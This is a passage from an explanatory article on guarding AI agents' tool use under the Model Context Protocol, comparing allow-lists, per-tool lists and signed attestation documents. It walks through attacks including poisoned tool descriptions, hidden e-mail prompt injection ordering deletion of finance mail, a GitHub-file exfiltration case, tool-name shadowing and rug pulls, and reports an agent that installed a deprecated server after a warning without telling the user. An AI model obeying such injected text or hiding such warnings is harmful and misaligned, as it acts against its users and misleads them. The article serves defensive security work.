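# Allow-lists and other partial guards on AI tool use without full cryptographic verification

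## How agents reach tools, and what goes unchecked

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are ordinary software functions such as searching a mailbox or querying a database. The model writes a request, a program executes it, and the model reads the result as text before choosing its next step. Tools come from many publishers, and in late 2026 most organisations that run agents cannot check cryptographically who wrote a tool, whether it has changed since someone last looked at it, or what code the publisher's machine is running.

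In the meantime they use simpler rules. The most familiar is the allow-list, a list of permitted servers, tools or network destinations; the software blocks anything not on it. An allow-list is only a partial guard because it blocks some harmful tool use without establishing that the use it permits is safe. Full cryptographic verification would go further by using digital signatures, which show that the holder of a particular key approved exactly these bytes, and attestations, which are signed statements about a server or its software, such as who built it. Security engineers disagree about whether to deploy the simple rules now, require signatures and attestations, or focus on confinement, which limits the files, data and network destinations a tool can reach, regardless of who wrote it. Much of the disagreement stems from how agents get tools and how little the software checks in the process.

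### Hosts, servers and the protocol between them

The model reaches tools only through a host, the application that runs the agent, connects it to tool servers and passes on its calls. Desktop assistants and code editors with built-in agents are hosts. A tool server is a program that offers functions the agent can call. Some servers run on the user's machine, where the host starts them like any other program. Others run on a publisher's machines, and the host reaches them over the internet.

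Most hosts and servers communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to systems built on the protocol, describes it as the de facto standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. When the project that maintains MCP announced the current version of the specification on 28 July 2026, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

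The *Architecture* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) gives the host most of the security work. The host decides which servers to connect to, obtains the user's consent, and passes each server only the parts of the conversation it needs. Servers, by contrast, "should be extremely easy to build". Metere (2026) argues in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that this minimalism led to the protocol's rapid adoption but also left a security gap. His company, Enclawed, distributes a product that fills the gap, so he has an interest in this diagnosis, but the specification's text supports most of it.

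### Following one call

For example, an office assistant might be connected to two servers. The mail server offers three tools: search, draft and delete. The document-scanning server offers one tool, which turns scanned pages into text by sending them to an outside text-recognition service. A user asks the assistant to find the landlord's latest invoice and draft a reply confirming the amount.

Before the model can do anything, the host has to learn what tools exist. It sends each server a message named `tools/list`, and each server answers with a description of itself. An abridged entry from the scanning server might look like this:

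```json
{
  "name": "read_pages",
  "description": "Extract the text from scanned pages",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "pages": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["pages"]
  }
}
```

The server supplies the entire entry. The host gives the model the entries from both servers, and the model reads them to pick a tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the design as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke tools on its own, based on the context and the user's request.

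An entry may also carry annotations, short risk labels that can mark a tool as read-only or its changes as destructive. If a server leaves both out, the host should assume that the tool changes things and that the changes may be destructive. But Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses in a March post that each label is a hint. Nothing guarantees that a label matches what the tool does. The mail server could mark `delete` as read-only and still comply with MCP. Hosts must treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

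A server can also change its list by adding, dropping or rewriting tools, and it can notify hosts that have subscribed to such notices. Each reply includes a lifetime during which the host can treat its copy as fresh. In the specification's example, this is 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. After that, the host may ask again and receive a different list.

The host uses the second message, `tools/call`, to run a tool. The model chooses `search`, the host sends that name and the search terms to the mail server, and the server returns the landlord's message. The invoice is a scan, so the model chooses `read_pages`, and the host sends the pages to the scanning server. The scanning server forwards them to the text-recognition company and returns the text. The model reads the amount and calls `draft`.

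The scanning call looks the same to the host as the mail search, because in both cases the host sends a name and some arguments and gets text back. Neither the request nor the response has a field recording that a third company now has a copy of the invoice.

The specification says that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that hosts should show users the inputs before sending them, to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. But it uses "should" for recommendations and "must" for requirements, so a host that completes a whole task without prompting the user is still compliant. Shen and colleagues add that prompts wear people down, and they list this consent fatigue as a threat.

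### Six questions a host might ask

The question "Is this tool safe?" is too broad to be very useful. It combines at least six narrower questions, and different mechanisms settle different ones.

| Question | In the office example | What MCP offers |
|---|---|---|
| Has the host reached this address? | Is the machine at the other end really the one at the scanning company's domain? | TLS, for remote servers |
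| May this user use the server? | May this employee's assistant open this mailbox? | OAuth, as an option |
| Is this an approved server? | Did anyone in the organisation agree to the scanning server? | Nothing |
| Is the tool unchanged? | Is `read_pages` still the tool that someone reviewed last spring? | A notice of list changes, from the server itself |
| Is the running code the published code? | Does the scanning company run the code it showed to reviewers? | Nothing |
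| Does it behave? | Do the pages go only where they should? | Untrusted hints, and advice to ask the user |

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the encryption behind every web address that begins with "https". When the host connects, the server presents a certificate showing that it controls the domain name in the address, so an eavesdropper on the network cannot pose as the scanning company. The certificate confirms where the host's messages go, but not whether they should go there, because anyone, including an attacker, can register a domain and get a valid certificate for it, as Metere points out. A server on the user's own machine has no domain, so the host can identify it only by the command it ran to start it.

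OAuth is a standard that lets a person authorize a program to act on an account held elsewhere without sharing the password. For example, a mail server refers an assistant to an authorization server, where the user signs in and agrees. The host, the program that runs the assistant, then receives a token, a string of characters that it attaches to each later request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this step optional. Its rules apply to servers that hosts reach over HTTP. A server that the host starts locally should take its credentials from the environment it runs in.

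When a deployment does use OAuth, each token names the server it is meant for, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires authorization servers to use HTTPS and recommends short-lived tokens, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Tokens can also carry scopes, which are permissions such as reading files without writing them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises starting with a small set of scopes and requesting more only when a task needs them. The office assistant, for example, would be safer with a mail token that doesn't let it delete messages.

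These measures protect the mailbox from unauthorized callers, but the host can't use them to determine whether the server on the other end is trustworthy. A user can sign in correctly, grant the right scopes, and still give a valid token to a malicious server.

The remaining four questions go largely or entirely unanswered. According to Metere, TLS and OAuth don't establish whether the host may use a server as a tool provider, or how sensitive the data sent to it may be. MCP has no field for data sensitivity either, so the scanning server has no standard way to declare that it may handle invoices but not medical records. An allow-list specifies, from outside the protocol, which servers the host may use.

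A tool can change in its definition or its code. The host receives the definition every time it asks for the tool list, so it could keep a copy and compare, but the specification does not require this. The host never receives a remote server's code. The program behind `read_pages` could start copying every page to a second address while the tool's name, description and inputs stayed the same, and neither MCP message would change. Shen and colleagues state that the protocol does not require cryptographic server identity or content integrity, and that trust rests on a web address or a local file path.

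It is hard to see how any protocol message could establish that a tool will behave acceptably. A tool can come from its true author, arrive unaltered, and run exactly the published code, yet still do something its users would never have agreed to.

### Five ways the errand can go wrong

A malicious server is one whose publisher intends harm from the start. Suppose the employee, looking for a scanning tool, installs one that an attacker has disguised as a well-known product. According to the project's security guidance, local servers run with the same privileges as the host. If the tool runs locally, it can therefore read the employee's files as soon as it starts, even if the agent never calls it. The guidance requires hosts that offer one-click installation to display the exact command and get the user's approval before running it. It also recommends, but does not require, a sandbox, which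 is a restricted environment that limits what a program can access.

A remote server can also do damage while a client is connecting to it. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in `mcp-remote`, a widely used connector, that affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. A malicious server could run commands on the user's machine by supplying a doctored web address during the OAuth sign-in, the part of MCP with the most security engineering.

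A malicious server can also receive calls meant for another server, because tool names have to be unique only within each server. If the scanning server also lists a tool named `search`, a host that doesn't distinguish between the two tools may send it the mailbox query. Metere calls this attack tool-name shadowing. The specification recommends that hosts prefix each tool name with a server identifier, and warns against using a server's self-reported name, since two servers may well report the same one.

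A tool can also change after it is approved, which security researchers call a rug pull. The organisation might review the scanning server in spring and approve it as harmless. If the company is sold in autumn, or an attacker gets into its systems, the server could start keeping a copy of every page. In the variant that Metere calls schema drift, the tool's visible definition changes as well. The tool first shows the host a harmless list of inputs, then changes what it requires before the call. For example, `read_pages` might start requiring the text of the e-mail that the scan came with, and the model would probably supply it to complete the task. In benchmarks that Metere cites, models set up with a permissive persona completely failed to detect such drift.

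An attacker can poison a tool description without any faulty code, by writing instructions to the model into the text that `tools/list` returns. The scanning server's entry might say that, for accurate results, the assistant should first search the mailbox for password-reset messages and include them with the pages. The host gives the model this text along with every other tool description, and the model cannot reliably distinguish documentation from instructions. If it followed the instruction, it would search the mailbox through the genuine mail server. Shen and colleagues note that attackers can also hide such text in the descriptions of individual inputs, and they cite community reports of poisoned descriptions in two public registries of MCP servers, Smithery and Glama.

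Prompt injection can happen even when both servers are genuine and their descriptions accurate. It is text in content the agent reads that steers it to act against its user's wishes, and a mailbox is full of text from strangers. An e-mail that turns up in the search for the invoice might contain a line, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to delete everything from the finance department. `delete` is a legitimate tool for a mail server to offer, and if the token permits deletion, the server will delete the messages, even though the first five questions in the table would all have had satisfactory answers. Metere built his system with this case in mind. He wanted an agent to use Google's mail server without giving the model every tool the server might offer, such as one that deletes every message.

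Shen and colleagues report that attackers used the method in early 2025, placing malicious files in public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. A developer's assistant read one of the files through a legitimate GitHub tool, and the file's text led it to use a second tool to send data out of private repositories. Sandboxing did not help because the assistant itself had the privileges the attack needed.

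The last threat requires no attacker, because a trusted tool can leak data by working as designed. The scanning server sends pages to the text-recognition company to have them read. If that company keeps copies, or if the user scans a payroll sheet instead of an invoice, confidential material has left the organisation. Many companies run data-loss-prevention systems to catch such leaks at the edge of the network, but Shen and colleagues warn that these systems often do not inspect the contents of MCP messages. In this example, the onward transfer also starts from the scanning company's machines, outside the network that the organisation can monitor.

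Shen and colleagues included a threat in their catalogue of 38 only if somebody had documented a successful attack, in a laboratory or in the field. The catalogue is therefore evidence that the attacks work, but it is little evidence of how often an ordinary office would meet one.

### Where the standard stands

The revision of 28 July 2026 was the largest since the protocol's launch, and a good part of it concerned security. Model Context Protocol (2026), the post that introduced the release candidate, lists six proposals that harden authorization. The most important is meant to prevent a mix-up attack. A host deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one can try to trick the host into handing over a login code issued by an honest one. Under the new rules, the host records which authorization server it is dealing with and must reject a reply that names a different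 one. Another proposal ties a host's stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them.

These repairs are sensible, and all of them concern the first two questions in the table, chiefly the second. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the revision's changelog, has no entry for signing tool definitions or attesting what code a server runs. The revision does make tool lists easier to cache and requires servers to state how long each copy stays fresh. This reduces traffic for hosts, but a fresh copy can still contain a poisoned description. Metere and others have proposed ways to add signatures on top of the protocol, but these change nothing for hosts that do not adopt them.

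In *The New MCP Roadmap*, lead maintainer Soria Parra (2026) presented the project's August roadmap, which moves agent identity into the priority areas. API Evangelist's *The MCP Roadmap Is An API Roadmap* (2026) lists all five areas, including "agent identity and enterprise-ready security" and a hardened transport layer. In its plain meaning, agent identity tells a server who is calling. Telling the host who wrote a tool is a separate task that none of the five headings names, though work on enterprise security could conceivably grow to include it.

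The July specification was still the latest version in late November 2026. On 11 November, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a regular schedule of two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027, so the July text stays in force over the winter. A day earlier, the project had described an experimental extension for transferring files. The draft lets a tool require each file to arrive with a digest, a fingerprint computed from the file's bytes that changes if the bytes do. The July specification has no digest field for the definition of the tool that receives the file.

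## The case for deploying simple rules now

Staff are already connecting agents to tool servers, and hosts won't have a standard way to check who wrote a tool until spring 2027 at the earliest. Engineers who favour simple rules would therefore start with a list of servers the organisation accepts, have every host refuse the rest, and leave signatures for later. The list is a short text file, which an organisation that already manages its staff's software can distribute like any other setting. Tool publishers and the protocol's maintainers don't have to do anything.

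Without an allow-list, anyone running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can by default connect any MCP server they choose, according to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its own directory against listing criteria, but it does not audit the security of any server. Use of the protocol is also growing quickly. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that monthly downloads of the development kits had risen fourfold within the year. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company OX Security analyzed over 15,000 MCP servers and found shortcomings.

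ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* covers OX Security's research from earlier in the year on how hosts start local servers. A host does this by running a command from its configuration. The researchers put other commands there in a tool called GPT Researcher, and the machine ran them even when no tool server started. They also reported running commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers. Anthropic called this expected behaviour because the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. OX Security replied that developers are not security engineers and that the protocol's own software should protect them. Whichever side is right, the user decides whether to run a program. An allow-list gives that decision to an administrator, who can look into the program first.

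The check also always gives the same answer for the same input. It runs in ordinary code outside the model, so it applies whatever an e-mail has persuaded the model to attempt. Relying on the model to notice trouble is less dependable. In benchmarks Metere cites, models had to use reasoning to catch a malicious tool that reused a legitimate tool's name, and they quickly got worse at this as the context window, the text a model can take in at once, filled up. A better model might do better, but an administrator can read a list and work out in advance what it will block.

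Signatures are not yet available for most of the servers people want to use. Metere proposes that each server publish a signed document, but Google does not publish one for its mail server, so his own product connects without it. The product relies instead on a locally approved entry for the server and a list of the tools the agent may use there.

### How GitHub and Claude Code enforce a server list

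GitHub's version, for its coding assistant Copilot, uses a file called `managed-settings.json` that an administrator keeps in a private repository. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot fetches the file at each sign-in, holds it in memory and refreshes it hourly. A new rule should therefore reach signed-in users within about an hour. The file overrides the user's own configuration files for the settings it supports.

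In August 2026 GitHub added two settings for tool servers, `allowedMcpServers` and `deniedMcpServers`, which it describes in GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings*. If the office assistant from the previous section used the same format, its list might look like this:

```json
{
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mail.example.com/*" },
    { "serverUrl": "https://scan.example.com/*" }
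  ],
  "deniedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://scan.example.com/beta/*" }
  ]
}
```

The asterisk stands for any text, so the list permits everything on the two domains except the scanning company's test area. When an employee adds a server, the host compares the server's address with the entries. It rejects any address that matches a deny entry, even if the address also matches an allow entry, and any address that matches no entry. GitHub converts addresses to a standard form before comparing them, so nobody can evade a rule by writing the same address differently.

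Local servers have no web address, so an entry for one gives the exact command and arguments that start it. The match needs to be exact because, as the OX Security work showed, whatever is in that field will run. GitHub also lets administrators match a server by name, but only as a convenience, since users can name a server whatever they like.

The policy fails closed, so a client blocks any configuration that is malformed or that it cannot verify. A missing bracket may stop people from working, but it should not let in unlisted servers. When policies come from several layers, a server must pass every one. For example, if one layer permits both office servers and another permits only the mail server, the scanning server does not load. Adding a layer can therefore only narrow what is permitted, although the enterprise's owner can mark the settings as overridable and let teams define their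 own lists.

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, is one of the hosts that enforce these settings. According to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*, neither a user's settings nor a file in a project can widen the list. VS Code checks commands and addresses again after it fills in any variables, so a harmless-looking entry cannot turn into a different server. An empty allow-list blocks every server, but removing the setting returns VS Code to whatever access rules applied before.

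GitHub offers an older alternative, in which the organisation hosts its own registry (a catalogue of servers) and restricts staff to the servers listed there. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* recommends the settings file over the registry. The registry method matches servers only by name or ID, and users can bypass it by editing their configuration files.

Claude Code uses the same two setting names but offers more ways to combine them. The strictest option is a separate file, `managed-mcp.json`, which gives every user a fixed set of servers and stops them from adding others. An administrator can instead publish a list of approved servers and let each user pick from it. This requires both the allow-list and `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`. Without the second setting, Claude Code merges the organisation's list with the user's, so users can permit any server by adding it to their own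 list.

Before loading a server, Claude Code merges the lists that apply, checks the deny entries and then checks the allow entries. It repeats these checks when a user reconnects a server. Once the allow-list contains at least one web address, every remote server subject to the list must match a listed address, so a user can't load an unlisted server by giving it an approved name. According to Anthropic, some servers aren't checked against the allow-list, including built-in ones, such as the one that connects Claude Code to Chrome, and most of those that the organisation itself supplies.

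Other products have similar controls. Amp's *Enterprise Managed Settings*, for instance, describes rules for allowing and blocking MCP servers in its coding agent. But each list works only in the hosts that enforce it. GitHub's list covers the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code. The Claude and Codex agents that developers can run inside VS Code cannot enforce Copilot's managed settings, so VS Code turns these agents off by default when an organisation uses those settings. An administrator can turn them back on, but the agents then run without Copilot's managed server controls. An organisation with several hosts therefore needs to check each one, and Microsoft advises testing with a harmless operation that the policy should block.

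### Permitted tools on a permitted server

A list of approved servers controls which servers the host may connect to, but not what the agent may do on them. The agent needs only `search` and `draft` to handle the landlord's invoice, but the mail server also offers `delete`. If approving the server also approves every tool it offers, an instruction hidden in an e-mail can lead the agent to delete the mailbox.

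Metere points out that a typical host passes on to the model anything a server adds later, so approving a whole server also means approving tools that don't exist yet. A reviewer who approved a server in spring after checking its three tools has effectively approved a fourth tool added in autumn.

Metere keeps a closed list of permitted tools for each server. For Google's mail server, the list includes tools for listing labels, searching threads and creating drafts. The host checks every call against the list before sending it and refuses any tool that isn't listed, even if the server offers the tool and the model tries to call it. A server without a list cannot receive any calls. The host also logs each refusal, so the administrator can notice attempts to use forbidden tools.

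In simplified form, the office assistant's tool list would be:

```json
{
  "https://mail.example.com/mcp": ["search", "draft"],
  "https://scan.example.com/mcp": ["read_pages"]
}
```

Suppose the agent now attempts three calls. The first would send the invoice to the approved scanning server. The second would send it to a server with a similar address, which the agent found in a message. The third would delete the finance department's e-mails.

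| Call | Server list | Tool list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_pages` at `scan.example.com` | Permitted | Permitted | The host sends the pages |
| `read_pages` at `scan-example.net` | No match | Not consulted | The host never connects |
| `delete` at `mail.example.com` | Permitted | Not on the list | The host refuses before sending anything |

The server list alone would not have blocked the deletion. The tool list could have blocked both bad calls without the server list, because `scan-example.net` has no entry there, but the server list acts earlier. It keeps the host from loading an unapproved server, so the model never reads that server's tool descriptions. The tool list also handles the name collision described earlier. If the scanning server starts to offer its own `search`, the host will refuse to call it, because `search` is listed only under the mail server. But neither list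 checks what the agent sends, so the permitted call would still go through if the pages were a payroll sheet.

A mail token without permission to delete would also have saved the finance department's messages. But the publisher decides which OAuth scopes exist, and they may be too broad for the task. The organisation that runs the host can make its tool list as narrow as it likes.

Commercial products already filter by tool. In March, the security vendor SurePath AI (2026) announced a product that removes blocked tools from the information sent to the AI service, so the model cannot choose them. An administrator can list tools to allow or block, or can allow all read-only tools at once. The last option is quicker to set up, but its reliability depends on how accurately the product identifies read-only tools.

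### What the tool-name tests show

Metere tested the tool check by trying to get forbidden names past it. The tests used stand-ins for real servers, with a counter that recorded every attempted network write. A fixed suite of 31 evasions included `list_labels; delete_everything`, which attaches a forbidden command to a permitted name. Others changed the capitalization, inserted invisible characters or used look-alike letters from other alphabets. Metere calls the suite hand-written in one place and credits it to a language model in another. The host refused all 31, admitted only the two names that were exactly right, and made no network write on any refused call.

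In a larger run, Metere had a language model, Llama 3.2, invent names over 1,500 rounds. It produced 47,945, of which 27,025 were distinct. About 9,000 of these relied on spaces or control characters, about 3,500 chained commands, and 42 changed only the capitalization of a permitted name. The host again refused every one without writing to the network. In another test, against Google's live mail server, the host sent a permitted call and stopped a forbidden one before any network call.

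The results show that exact matching works as specified. The host refuses any name that differs from the listed ones, however cleverly it is disguised. Metere makes much the same point when he writes that a stronger model would only produce "more inventive denials". The 27,025 names are therefore closer to one test repeated many times than to 27,025 separate pieces of evidence. They could have exposed a programming mistake, such as code that strips out invisible characters before comparing names or code that contacts the server before checking the name, but neither mistake appeared.

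The tests do not show that the permitted tools are safe, and an attacker who can use a permitted tool does not need to disguise a forbidden one. An attacker could use an e-mail to tell the office assistant to search for scanned contracts and pass them to `read_pages`. Both tools are on the list, so the host would make both calls. Metere says that his system does not stop an approved server from misbehaving within its permitted tools. He ran the tests himself on his own company's system, but the fixed suite comes with the open-source edition, so others can repeat it.

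### When agents install abandoned servers

An allow-list can also catch mistakes that don't involve a malicious server. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a study by Glow Labs, a security company's research group. When a developer asks a coding agent to "set up a GitHub MCP", the agent has to decide which package to install. Glow Labs reviewed transcripts of real sessions and found agents choosing deprecated servers that their maintainers had abandoned. In the GitHub example, the agent passed over the server that GitHub maintains and chose an old reference server from Anthropic, whose repository has a notice that no security updates are coming.

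Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so its figures do not measure how often agents make this mistake. In 98% of those sessions, the agent appears to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. The pattern appeared in several products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

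Abandoned servers are a risk because nobody fixes their flaws. Glow Labs found four high-severity flaws in the old reference servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser, and an attacker who can get text in front of the agent could use the flaw to run any command on the developer's machine. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and that no fix would come from that repository. Zorz reports no known attacks using the flaws so far. Glow Labs counted more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025, but download counts usually include repeat and automated downloads, so the number of people affected may be far lower.

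A signature would not help much here, because the old package does come from its stated publisher and may well be unaltered. The problem is that the agent chose the package, rather than anyone in the organisation. A server allow-list would help because it blocks any server that nobody has approved, even if the administrator has never heard of the package or doesn't know that its maintainers have abandoned it.

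An allow-list also doesn't rely on the agent to act on a warning. In one session, an agent looked up a package, received a message that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, notes that the makers of hosts could refuse deprecated servers, but that this would work only if all of them did. Updating the models' knowledge would be expensive. An organisation can write its own list without waiting for either.

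An allow-list has two limits. An organisation that approved the old GitHub server before its maintainers abandoned it may still have it on the list, and the host will keep loading it until somebody removes the entry. The list also covers only what the host loads as a tool server. A coding agent that can run commands on the machine might still download the same package and run it as an ordinary program, so the organisation would need a separate rule for commands.

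### Allow-lists and deny-lists

With a deny-list, the host instead loads everything except the entries on the list. To stop the abandoned servers, an administrator would have had to learn about each one and add it. Public vulnerability catalogues would not have helped, because the main one had no entries for the flaws that Glow Labs found. Deliberate attackers are even harder to keep up with, because they can register a new domain as soon as the old one is on the list.

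Mistakes in an allow-list are also easier to notice than mistakes in a deny-list. In Claude Code, an address without a port number matches only the standard port, unless the hostname contains an asterisk. According to Anthropic, a deny entry for `https://staging.example.com/*` therefore does not block a server at `https://staging.example.com:8443/api`. The server loads, and nobody has a reason to complain. The same mistake in an allow-list makes the host refuse a legitimate server, so somebody complains and the administrator corrects the entry.

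With tools, the difference matters when a server adds a new one. If the office only denied `delete`, and the mail server later added a tool called `empty_folder`, the agent could use it immediately. With the allow-list above, the agent could not use the new tool until somebody approved it.

Deny-lists are still useful alongside allow-lists. They can remove a test area from an otherwise approved domain, as in the office example, or block a server quickly after an incident. GitHub and Claude Code give deny entries priority for this reason. In Claude Code, users can also add their own deny entries, so an employee can refuse a server that the organisation permits.

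A deny-list on its own makes the most sense where staff constantly try new servers and the agent can reach little of value. A research team testing public tools on a machine with no confidential data might reasonably accept the extra risk to avoid asking for permission every day. That reasoning doesn't apply to an assistant with access to the company's mail.

### What a list costs to run

Writing a list takes little effort, but keeping it correct takes regular work. Someone has to examine each server before approving it and again when it changes. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an example from Corelight, a security company, which froze five servers and the packages they depend on so that none could change. Over the next two weeks, its staff's machines started the servers 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original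 record every time.

But frozen software misses fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already out of date, including some that were important for security. James Lagermann, who led the work, has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night and has any vulnerable server updated the next morning. A small office is unlikely to manage that for many servers, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

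Exceptions add to the work, such as when one team needs a server that the others don't. Commands must match exactly, so even when a developer needs just an extra option in the command that starts a local server, the list has to change. A tool list also needs changing whenever a publisher renames a tool.

The meaning of the rules can also change. In older versions of Claude Code, every server in the organisation's fixed file also had to pass the allow-list. From version 2.1.259, most of them no longer have to. If an administrator had used the allow-list to block some of those servers, they would load after the update without any prompt or notice. Anthropic tells administrators to add deny entries for such servers before their users upgrade.

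Allow-lists also burden employees, mainly by making them wait for approval. Someone who needs a new server this afternoon may not get an answer until next week, and may not know that they need to ask. When a new rule blocks a server that an employee already uses, Claude Code removes the server from the displayed list without warning, and Anthropic advises administrators to tell the people affected. Claude Code also has no built-in catalogue of approved servers, so the organisation has to publish its own, for example on an internal wiki. The organisation can avoid some of these surprises by recording which servers and tools staff use before writing the list.

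If approval is too slow, people may go around the list. *Your policy is why they went around you* (Heaton, 2026) discusses a September warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre about staff using AI outside their organisation's approved systems. The centre cited research finding that 71% of employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. Heaton notes that *Infosecurity Magazine* traces the figure to Microsoft research on UK employees. The figure covers AI tools in general, so it doesn't measure how many people would evade a list of tool servers, but it suggests that many staff will use something else when the approved tools don't meet their needs.

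An employee at the office who can't get a scanning server approved may upload the invoice to a consumer service from a personal account. The organisation's list has no effect there, and its logs don't record the transfer. Heaton, who works for a technology consultancy, argues that bans fail when policy does not meet the business's needs. On that view, the office should have a usable scanning server on the list before it blocks all the others.

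## The case for requiring signatures and attestation

An allow-list entry records that somebody in the organisation once approved a name, a command or a web address. In the office example, a reviewer looked at the scanning server in spring and added `https://scan.example.com/*` to the list. By autumn the company had a new owner and `read_pages` had a new description, but the entry still matched because the address was the same.

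Engineers who want signatures argue that even a carefully maintained allow-list leaves the host unable to recognise the publisher or the version of the tool that the reviewer approved. A digital signature lets the host check that the holder of a key it already trusts approved the exact bytes it received. If anyone has altered those bytes, the check fails, and the host can refuse them before the model reads anything.

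Shen and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack of the kind these engineers have in mind. A security team audits and approves a server. Weeks later, an attacker breaks into the server and rewrites the description of its file-reading tool to include instructions to send data out. Hosts keep trusting the server because none of them kept a fingerprint of the approved tool, and the attacker collects thousands of SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines. According to *MCPGuard* (2025), users would find such a change extremely hard to detect, because MCP doesn't require publishers to sign versions or hosts to check where an update came from.

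People who favor requiring signatures can still support allow-lists. Metere's product checks both a signed document and a tool list. He thinks a lone user may reasonably accept the risk of unsigned servers but a bank or hospital cannot, partly because it could not later prove which servers it had admitted and why.

### Signing a document, step by step

Suppose the scanning company wants hosts to be able to check who it is and how sensitive the data it receives may be. Under Metere's proposal, it publishes a short document at a fixed path on its website:

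```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "com.example.scan",
  "publisher": "example-scanning",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "clearance": "internal",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["scan.example.com"],
  "signerKeyId": "example-scanning-2026",
  "signature": "(64 bytes, written as text)"
}
```

The `clearance` field gives the most sensitive class of data the server may handle. Metere's default scale starts with public, internal, confidential and restricted, followed by two higher levels. Hospitals, banks and governments can use their own scales.

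To sign the document, the company first creates a pair of keys: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it hands out. A signing program combines the private key with the document's bytes to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits those bytes, but can't use the public key to produce a new signature.

A signature is valid only for the exact bytes that were signed, but two programs can write the same document differently. Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, a draft security layer for MCP, gives the example of the number 1.0, which JavaScript writes as `1` and Python as `1.0`. A signature over one version would fail against the other. The signer and host therefore both convert the document to an agreed format, called a fixed serialisation, before signing or checking it. Metere's serialisation covers nine named fields, leaves out the signature,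 and sorts the field names and the members of each list.

Anyone can create a key pair, so a valid signature from an unknown key doesn't show that the signer can be trusted. The host needs a trust root, the set of keys it accepts as authorities. The office's administrator adds the scanning company's public key to it and records which clearance levels the company may certify with that key. In the stricter edition of Metere's product, the host locks the trust root at startup, so nobody can add another key while the host is running.

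The administrator can also give a key an expiry date, which limits how long a thief could use it. A signed document needs further protection because it is public and anyone can copy it. The `netAllowedHosts` field lists the web domains where the document is valid, so a copy on `scan-example.net` fails. The list is signed too, so the copier cannot edit it. But the field is optional, and a document without it passes this check at any address.

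### Eight checks before the first call

Metere's host fetches the document and runs eight checks in a fixed order, stopping at the first failure.

| The host confirms that | This stops |
|---|---|
| The document is readable and describes an MCP server | Someone passing off a document signed for another purpose, such as a software extension |
| It has a signature and names a key | Unsigned claims |
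| The key is in the trust root | An attacker who signs with a key of their own |
| The key has not expired | Use of a key after its expiry date |
| The key may vouch for the stated clearance | A genuine signer claiming a higher clearance than the administrator allowed |
| The signature fits the document | Forgery, and any edit made after signing |
| The clearance is high enough for this connection | An honest server receiving data above its level |
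| The server's address is on the document's list, if it has one | A genuine document copied to another site |

A document must pass all eight checks whatever their order, so the order mainly affects which reason for rejection the host logs and how much work it does on worthless documents. Metere, however, considers the order important for security.

Two of the checks prevent a server from raising its own level. If the scanning company changed `internal` to `restricted` after signing, the signature would no longer match the document. If it instead signed a new document listing `restricted`, the signature would be valid, but the host would reject the document because the administrator had approved the key only up to `internal`.

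The clearance comparison is coarse because the administrator sets the required level for the whole connection. The host would therefore not detect a payroll sheet among the invoices. Metere leaves content inspection to other software.

In the stricter edition, the host refuses to connect when a check fails. The open edition runs the same checks but returns a warning, which the host can explicitly override to connect. Both editions log the outcome.

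### Why every forgery failed

Metere tested the checks on two valid documents and 12 invalid ones. He made each invalid document by changing one thing in a valid one, such as removing the signature or raising the clearance after signing. The host accepted both valid documents and refused all 12 others, each at the check he expected. He then had Llama 3.2, the model that had invented the tool names, write forged documents over another 1,500 rounds. It produced 14,378 distinct forgeries that a program could parse, and the host refused them all.

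The large number of attempts adds little evidence, because the model had no private key. A forgery passes only if its signature fits a key in the trust root, and without the private key the model would have to guess the signature or break the signature scheme, Ed25519. Ed25519 is designed so that the best known attack takes roughly 2^128 operations, and 14,378 attempts is fewer than 2^14. A more capable model could write a more convincing document, but that wouldn't help the forgery pass, because the host's check doesn't depend on how convincing the document is.

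Metere learned more from the hand-made cases, which showed that an earlier version did not properly enforce the list of permitted addresses. The cryptography was sound, but the code around it ignored an important field.

Neither test covers a stolen key or an administrator who trusts the wrong company. Metere assumes that the attacker has no trusted private key and cannot alter the trust root. These assumptions are fair for testing the code, but a real attacker would probably try to steal a key before trying to forge a signature.

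### Signing definitions, calls and builds

Metere's document identifies a server and its clearance but does not cover the descriptions or code of the server's tools. Other proposals call for signing those instead.

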